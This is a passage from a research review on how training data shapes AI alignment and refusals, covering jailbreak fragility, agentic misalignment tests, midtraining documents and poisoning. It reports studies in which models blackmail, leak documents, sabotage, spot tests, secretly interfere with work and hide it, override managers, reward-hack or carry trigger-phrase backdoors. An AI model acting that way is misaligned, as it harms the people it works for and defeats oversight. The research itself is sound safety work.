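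The method of later training also affects how easily a model can be jailbroken. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks using six objectives and then tried to jailbreak them. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference. At 200,000 tokens and above, SFT and DPO had made the models increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, had not. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model, which solved 60% of the problems. Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time against the model trained this way, which solved 73.5% of the problems.

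The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT, compared with 10.1% after inoculation prompting and 11.5% after training with a KL penalty. On the other three datasets, the six averages were too close to separate. ORPO also had an advantage because its preference pairs contrasted safe with unsafe responses, so the model continued to receive safety training while it learned mathematics. DPO used the same kind of pairs and did worse, so the added safety training alone can't explain ORPO's result.

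Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. With enough training, agreement rose after both SFT and inoculation prompting, but not after ORPO or training with a KL penalty. Inoculation prompting protected the models' refusals better than their character, so a developer who checks only refusals after fine-tuning could miss a change in values.

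### Mixing the old data back in

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means adding some of the old training data to the new. Ung and colleagues report that retraining on a small portion of the forgotten task helped their models recover. Bianchi's experiments suggest that mixing data can also work for refusals, since 500 safety examples mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones had a large effect. But the ordinary examples were harmless, and the tests resembled the safety examples.

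In a harder case, described in *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They looked for ways to keep the model well behaved on other subjects using only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data didn't help, and general alignment even fell slightly. Giving the examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

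The model had overfitted to the alignment examples, learning to reproduce those particular answers without keeping the broader behaviour they represented. A KL penalty made better use of the same data. It penalized any change in the probabilities the model assigned on those examples, instead of training the model to imitate the answers. DPO with pairs of good and bad answers also did better than simple mixing. A commenter was surprised by how much better the penalty did than mixing, because the penalty should be much like adding more of the same examples if the model had written the answers itself. Some of the difference may therefore depend on who wrote the answers.

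The content of the replayed data also mattered. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's suggested answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. It stopped agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems only when the replayed examples showed the assistant correcting mistakes on such problems. Replaying examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities did little to help.

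The pattern is clearer in a toy version, in which the researchers taught a model a rule for assigning colours to points, each paired with a word from one of seven categories. They then reversed the rule only for words about positive emotions. The model reversed it for every category, so its accuracy on the other six fell to zero. Replaying one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. Replaying five words from a category often helped other categories too, but accuracy hardly recovered on words about negative emotions, the category closest to the one that had changed.

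To preserve a skill during further training, a developer can replay a sample of old problems and then test the model on new ones. This also works for refusals if the sample is varied and includes harmless requests. It works less well for values, because the developer has no examples of the situations that matter most. A KL penalty only partly solves this problem, since the developer still has to choose the examples on which the model should stay the same.

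### One cause or two?

Refusal might be easy to install and easy to lose for the same reason. The pretrained model can already recognize harm and write a refusal, so training would need to change very little, and a small change is easy to reverse. Qi, Panda and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, since they trace both the success and the failure of refusal training to the opening words of the model's response. Ten examples were enough to make s1.1 refuse almost all harmful requests, and also enough to remove almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

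The number of examples doesn't explain why refusals are fragile. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards were fragile despite extensive safety training. In Ung's experiments, models forgot some tasks much more than others even though every task had the same amount of data. The training method also affects how far into a response safety training reaches. Recovery examples and staged DPO both extended that reach, although the model's pretrained knowledge was unchanged. If that knowledge made refusals fragile, these changes shouldn't have helped.

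A better explanation is that pretraining makes a shallow solution available, and ordinary refusal training doesn't require a deeper one. Later training then tends to weaken refusal, because most of it rewards doing what the user asks. If this is right, a developer can still use few examples and avoid some of the fragility by including harmless requests and examples where the model starts to comply but then refuses, and by testing refusals again after further fine-tuning.

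Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a model can learn an answer format from about 100 examples. Training such a model on ten examples in a different format would help decide between the explanations. If behaviours are fragile because they take few examples to learn, the ten examples should erase the first format everywhere, just as ten harmful examples erased GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If the first format survives, refusals are fragile more because of how developers train them than because of how few examples they take to learn.

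## How much data values need before they generalize

Data efficiency is the improvement a method gets from a given amount of training data, and it depends on the test. Training on ten examples made one model refuse almost every harmful request on a test, but those requests were of the same kind as the training examples. A dataset can greatly improve conduct in situations like its examples and have no effect elsewhere. This makes data efficiency harder to define for value training, which is meant to produce good conduct in situations that nobody foresaw.

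### The agentic misalignment evaluation

The blackmail scenario that Kutasov and colleagues use comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that can send emails for a fictional company without approval. Alex can blackmail an executive or, in a second scenario, leak military blueprints to a competitor that asks for them.

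The researchers applied two kinds of pressure, separately and together. One was a plan to replace Alex that day. The other was a conflict between the company's new strategy and the goal in Alex's instructions, which was usually to serve American interests. They also closed off honest alternatives, for example with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind.

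| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, once in a hundred runs.

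These rates don't predict how often agents would blackmail people at work, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave. Models may also recognize a test. When the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in an evaluation. A lower rate after training could mean that the model has better values, or only that it spots tests more often.

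### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared their chat datasets on Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the model's misalignment rate over three tests, in which an agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published these scenarios, so they could not have been in its pretraining data. Its initial misalignment rate was 22%.

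They first trained it on close imitations of the tests, using about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI judge found that the model had declined the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training was even less effective, probably because that model was also a poor judge of such situations.

The small effect surprised the team. A plausible reason is that Sonnet 4 already declined the unethical option most of the time, so transcripts selected for that outcome mostly showed it what it would have done anyway.

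Next, they gave the model extra instructions for writing its responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The agent declined in both sets of transcripts, but with the extra instructions it more often explained its ethical reasons. In one transcript written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but most of its answer is about the safety problems the rival causes. In one written with them, an AI reasons that changing performance data would falsify records and decides to object through proper channels.

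Training on responses with ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the gain came from what the responses contained. About 85 million tokens of such data lowered the rate to about 1%. The reasons appeared in the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's separate thinking step for all these datasets.

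### Advice to people in dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, which contained no agents, users ask Claude for advice when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a new threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests keeping human approval for the riskiest actions.

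Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of imitation tests, a 28-fold gain in efficiency. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of imitation tests. That assessment covers a broader range of failures.

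Most of the benefit depended on how Kutasov and colleagues prepared the responses. Claude drafted each one with instructions to follow its constitution, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

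The 28-fold figure doesn't separate the benefit of an unfamiliar setting from the benefit of better answers, because Kutasov and colleagues report no run in which imitation tests received the same final rewriting as the advice data. In the ablation without that rewriting, advice gave a rate of 19%, while ten times as many tokens of imitation tests, also written with extra instructions, gave 3%. Counting training tokens also leaves out the effort of producing them, since each advice conversation took several rounds of drafting and review.

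The published example is a little over 1,000 tokens long. At that length, 3 million tokens would be between 2,500 and 3,000 conversations, roughly the size of the small refusal datasets in the previous section. As with refusals, the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on responses it had written itself. It could already give better answers when shown the relevant principles, and training made it follow them without being shown them. This fits Millidge's claim that models learn a great deal about human values in pretraining. It also suggests that teaching a model to act on this knowledge can take little data, at least on these tests.

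### Why training on the test missed the wider fault

A developer who wants a model to write better code usually trains it on problems like those in the coding test. This works because users bring similar problems, so a better score usually means a more useful model. Few agents will ever face the situation in the blackmail test, where they find evidence of an affair minutes before a shutdown. The test is useful because an agent that resorts to blackmail there may also behave badly in many situations the developer hasn't thought of. Training on imitations of the test can stop the blackmail without changing what caused it.

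In Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot tests, which are scenarios with an unethical temptation, training on advice was 28 times as efficient as training on imitations. No such ratio can be calculated for held-out audits, because training on imitations brought no improvement there.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. They suggest that it treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way a story about an AI might go. In a variant of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct seems to have been tied partly to a particular character. Transcripts of that character declining one kind of temptation don't show how it should behave in other situations, whereas an explanation of why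 deception is wrong applies in many settings. The team tested a related remedy, training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs, but says it doesn't fully understand why its methods work.

Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. The usual advice therefore applies to refusal training when a developer can list the requests that matter. It fails for value training because the test covers only a small sample of the situations that matter.

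### Tools that the model never needed

Varied training data also helped in reinforcement learning. Scores on the honeypot tests improved faster when Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools and more varied instructions to conversations about harmful requests. Some instructions described a setting in which helping might be acceptable. Every conversation included a person, so the model got no practice at working alone.

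*Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial in its introduction, but as small though significant in its results section. The latter is the safer reading.

One explanation is that earlier training had paired harmlessness almost entirely with plain chat, so the model was less likely to apply it when tools were present. Adding tool descriptions to the training data would weaken that association even if the model never called a tool. But the team changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The result is consistent with *LIMA*, which found that variety in the data helped more than volume.

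### Similar results outside Anthropic

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found broad effects with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a normal RL mix with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations built independently of the training data. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

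In a stricter test, the special 5% covered only health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. Similarly, in the advice ablation, training on ethical dilemmas had little effect until Claude had rewritten the answers.

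Some of the gain came with more refusals, which rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But among prompts that both models answered, the specially trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, though by only 3.6 points on average. This makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from the model recognizing tests. All these runs used the same 5% share, so they can't show how small a share would have been enough.

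Training on narrow data can generalize broadly in small models too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that gave unsafe responses to over 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses from a single category of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. An AI had revised the safe responses to fit one of four ethical outlooks: consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or subordination to humans. Even the copy that improved least gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often, and the improvement extended to types of harm filtered out of the training data.

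Most copies also came to endorse statements typical of the outlook behind their examples, although the result for subordination was less clear. The safety result is evidence about refusals, and these endorsements are evidence about values only as stated opinions. A model that endorses a statement about duty may still act badly as an agent.

The ethical outlook that worked best depended on how far the test was from the training data. Virtue ethics produced the safest model when the training examples covered all categories, but consequentialism did when they covered only harassment. A developer who compares datasets only on requests similar to the training examples could therefore choose one that generalizes less well.

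### Predicting how one value affects another

If training on one value also changes others, the amount of data a value needs depends on what else the model is learning. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open models on 15 values, one at a time. They counted how often each value appeared in the models' writing on political topics when the instructions also asked for it. Justice appeared in about half of the responses after training on roughly 3,600 preference pairs, while curiosity appeared in only 14% after training on more than four times as many.

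The amount of data didn't determine the outcome, but this doesn't prove that curiosity is harder to learn. Justice comes up naturally in political topics, and the curiosity data was less reliable. Human annotators found the intended value in 79% of a sample of justice responses but only 54% of curiosity responses. The instruction also accounted for much of the effect. In the post-trained Mistral model, training alone raised the values' average frequency from 2.8% to 4.5%, while instruction alone raised it to 43%.

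The side effect on refusals depended on the value. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law, together with the matching instruction, made models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer, and the drop was larger than the one from training for violence or deception. Training for every value made models more validating towards users, so a developer who trains for honesty could also get some flattery.

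In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to forecast such effects before training. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on 49 of those values separately. For each value, DPO used 4,000 preference pairs and SFT used data generated from 5,000 prompts. An AI then judged the models' actions in 11,188 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values.

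Let a be a model's score for following some value before training, and a′ its score after training on another value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

If honesty training raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives a G of −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tested which measure of similarity between two values best predicts G. Comparisons of the values' written descriptions barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Comparisons of the model's internal activity did much better, with correlations of up to 0.45. One of these comparisons uses the average difference in activity between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it.

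Even a perfect measure of similarity could reach a correlation of only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and so can't capture how the effects of training differ by direction. For example, honesty training might help fairness more than fairness training helps honesty. A correlation of 0.45 could help a developer decide which combinations to test first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the developer would still need to run the tests.

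The same measure also helped predict results for sets of values. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation. Models trained on sets whose values produced more similar internal activity were more likely to return to their values afterwards (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't predict this reliably, so a set of principles that reads as a coherent whole may be less coherent in the model's internal activity. But every single-value run used a fixed amount of data, so the study is better evidence about which values to combine than about how many examples each one needs.

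### Few scenarios and little evidence on scale

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test, and newer models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times on four newer models and concluded that a real test will need harder, less public scenarios.

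Testing models in new scenarios does turn up new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI research agent objects to an experiment that it believes will stop a model from withdrawing consent, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and then told the team. Opus 4.7 did so in two runs and Opus 4.8 in five. Anthropic had used its improved training methods on all three.

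Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and developed this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't rank the models fairly. The rates do show that a model can learn not to deceive people and still override them, which can't be seen from a perfect blackmail score.

The OpenAI results make it less likely that broad improvement from narrow data is specific to Anthropic's models. The 28-fold efficiency gain, however, comes from one company's model, constitution and tests. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Sonnet- and Haiku-class models and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. They saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but the training of those models also changed in other ways. It is therefore unknown whether a larger model would need more or fewer than 3 million tokens of advice, and how much ten times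 as many tokens would improve its behavior in unfamiliar situations.

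## Alignment documents in pretraining and midtraining

A developer who wants a model to be good at chemistry can fine-tune it on chemistry problems, and can also add chemistry texts earlier, while the model is still learning to predict ordinary documents. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that relying on fine-tuning alone costs more in the end, because the model has to be larger to match one that had specialist text in its pretraining. It recommends adding such text as early as possible, though too large a share eventually causes overfitting. Early exposure also makes what a model learns more resistant to later fine-tuning, according to work that Minder and colleagues review.

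The size of the gain depends on how closely the documents match the skill. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found improvements ranging from negligible to strong. The best midtraining data was closer to the target task than general web text was, and in a model with 70 million parameters, the correlation between this closeness and the improvement was 0.87.

The equivalent for alignment is to train a model on documents about AI systems that behave well. If the capability finding carries over, these documents should improve the model's behavior, and the improvement should last through later training. The improvement should also be largest in situations that resemble those in the documents, which would limit how useful the method is for training values.

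### Learning from what people write about AI

Web text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. A model that is told it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that it will behave badly, and then do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* and suggested that extra relevant text should improve alignment just as it improves capabilities.

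The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary mix. Another was trained without the documents that a blocklist had flagged, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's synthetic documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the aligned action, and in the other's they chose the misaligned one.

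The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The synthetic documents described scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set, and the other questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

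| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped just as much on questions they did not match, while the bad documents had no effect on those questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. But all the questions came from writing on AI safety and had the same two-choice format, so the second column is only a weak held-out test.

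Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same SFT and DPO, including about 150,000 safety conversations. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The benefit of the good documents lasted through this later training, but they lowered average capability scores by two to four points.

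Post-training slightly increased misalignment in the model trained on good documents. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety conversations, which were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, and the test, which was about deception and power-seeking by the AI. If so, refusal training was a poor way to preserve the values the documents had instilled.

### The same documents after reasoning training

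OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents in a pipeline closer to that of a commercial model. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of bad documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

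On the two-choice questions, the model trained on good documents scored best and the one trained on bad documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much better than the original study's models.

The order did not hold on less similar tests. On five of seven chat evaluations, including one of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. On a sixth, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better. The model trained on good documents did better only on the seventh, which tested for blackmail. In agent tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

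With either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in chat as it did with none. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to the model, which could help it learn good conduct during RL. Tice's team had seen a similar result, in which their model trained on bad documents behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. If salience is the cause, the documents help whether or not the AI in them behaves well. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents make models better at recognizing tests.

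### Documents about one character

Anthropic's documents describe a particular character, Claude. Kutasov and colleagues had models write many kinds of text about Claude's constitution, some about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and some about how Claude tends to behave. They added fictional stories in which an AI acts admirably and a narrator describes its reasons and state of mind. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets a boundary or stays calm under criticism, and none was written to target blackmail.

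After this training on a large set of documents and stories, and SFT on general conversations, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories alone helped, with only 14 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the stories' psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

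Models trained on the documents rewritten as chats, in which a user asks about Claude's values, remembered the constitution less well. One explanation is that a model learns facts mostly from documents and learns how to use those facts from chats. If new facts first appear in an assistant's answers, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up.

A model can learn what a constitution says without reliably acting on it. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash, early midtrained models could name the desired traits but did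 not reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged capabilities, the team found documents that helped on most of its four held-out safety tests, while SFT on example chats helped on all four.

Kutasov's team tested whether the improvement would last by putting several versions of a small Claude model through RL on harmlessness tasks. The versions trained on documents kept their lead throughout. This is an easier test of persistence than OpenAI's, because the RL rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described.

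### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues designed an experiment to separate what a model does from why it does it. Their method, model spec midtraining, trains a model on synthetic documents that explain a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tune the model on examples of that behaviour.

In the experiment's example chats, the assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value things that ordinary people can afford, because they like American things, or simply because of taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on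 the same cheese chats.

On tests unrelated to cheese, the affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, and the America model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but given general fine-tuning without the cheese chats showed their value less strongly, so the chats made the models more likely to act on the reasons given in the documents.

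This is direct evidence that documents can help with the problem that the same good behaviour is consistent with many different values. More chats about cheese could not have solved that problem.

In a more serious test, Li and colleagues used scenarios from the agentic misalignment evaluation. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited information shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

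The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data to match its results without them. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many plain examples, or about a tenth as many examples that included reasoning. These figures don't count the training on the documents themselves. The experiments used up to 80,000 examples, and at the high end Qwen3 did about as well on reasoning examples alone, with misconduct near zero either way. The documents may help less when fine-tuning data is plentiful, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

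Including reasons in the spec also helped. Some models trained on a spec containing only rules learned to reinterpret those rules to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did 20% of the time. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding an equal length of more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

### When later training points the other way

The fine-tuning data in the cheese experiment was compatible with both values, but real training data often favors one. For example, a model may be trained on documents that put honesty first and then on tasks that reward misleading answers.

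Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied such conflicts with an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that never mentions price, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 assignments where the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The cheese result therefore holds in a much larger model.

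The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with ones that fitted only the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change in its behavior.

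The 164 assignments were the only direct demonstrations of what to do when the motives conflict, since the other 98% gave no information about which motive to follow. It is reasonable for a model to learn from them, so the 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they were. The result does rule out relying on documents to protect a value from later training that even occasionally contradicts it.

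Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance was 53% with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, fine-tuning on some rules made models less likely to follow the rules that only the documents covered.

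Switching from SFT to RL also weakened the effect. With a different Gemma model, the documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after SFT but only 8 after RL without written reasoning, although the task was equally neutral between the two motives. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, and an invented trading game differs greatly from a real moral choice. Commercial developers may also have better training methods.

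Documents have not reliably prevented emergent misalignment either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a way to help developers find bugs. The aim was that if the model later learned to cheat, it would not generalise from cheating to being a bad character overall. It became broadly misaligned anyway. Tice and colleagues' documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

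### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the documents described | Training afterwards | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs in dilemmas like those in the test | SFT and DPO, including refusals | two-choice questions | 9% misaligned, against 34% |
| OpenAI | the same | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks | chat and agent tests | no consistent benefit |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, admirable AIs | SFT on general chats | blackmail | 65% to 19% |
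| Li and colleagues | a spec and its reasons | SFT on conduct that fits the spec | agentic misalignment | 68% to 5%, 54% to 7% |
| Baines and colleagues | a charter for dispatchers | SFT with 2% contrary examples | disputed assignments | 13% follow the charter, against 90% |

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI reproduced Tice's result on Tice's own questions, but with smaller differences. Blackmail is the main test that OpenAI and Anthropic share, and it was also the only chat evaluation on which good documents did better than bad ones. Both sets did substantially better on that test than no documents. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

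The amount of data is a less likely explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens might not have been enough, but Li's team got large effects from 41 million. The models' initial behavior may matter more. OpenAI's models already did well on the two-choice questions, which left less room for improvement, while the Qwen models misbehaved more than half the time.

The documents also differ in content. Tice's show many AIs making particular choices, with some explanation of why, while Anthropic's describe the character the model is about to play and discuss its principles at length. Li's comparison of specs shows that such differences can matter. But Anthropic's stories helped even when they weren't about Claude, so the documents don't have to name the model.

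The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is the training that followed the documents. When several experiments varied this training but kept the documents the same, the documents' effect changed greatly. Li's documents worked best when followed by matching examples. The models that Minder and colleagues pretrained with moral reflections chose better in unfamiliar dilemmas only if the SFT answers were written in the same voice as the reflections. OpenAI left out alignment fine-tuning, so it may have tested only half of the method. However, Kutasov's SFT data was mostly unrelated to good conduct, and blackmail still fell by more than two thirds. Training a model on Anthropic's documents and then applying OpenAI's reasoning training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the documents themselves.

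### Early or late

Tice and colleagues found little benefit from adding alignment documents early, although the advice from capability training is to add relevant text as early as possible. They gave one model 500 million tokens of these documents in the last 1% of base training and another model eleven times as many tokens throughout. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. After post-training, the model given documents late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given them throughout. The small advantage of adding documents throughout may not justify pretraining a model again.

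For values, the results from Minder's team point the other way. Early training had an advantage on unfamiliar dilemmas, and in their larger model, reflections added only at the end brought no improvement. The difference could be due to how closely the documents matched the test. Tice's documents covered much the same kinds of dilemma as the questions, whereas Minder's reflections were attached to ordinary web pages and averaged 53 tokens each. Late training may be enough for situations like those in the documents, and early training may be needed for others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that what a model learned last may be more salient to it, but that mixing the documents in from the beginning may have a stronger effect overall.

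Early reflections gave refusals no lasting protection. After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate using one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, for early and late versions alike. Scores on values also fell, but the early versions kept their lead. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data largely restored both refusals and values scores.

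### Share or number of documents

Tice's synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, such as the largest K2 model, 1% would be 150 billion tokens. If the number of documents matters rather than their share, a developer could use the same documents for a model of any size at a small fraction of the cost.

The strongest evidence that the number of documents needed stays fixed as models grow comes from research on data poisoning attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. The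 largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

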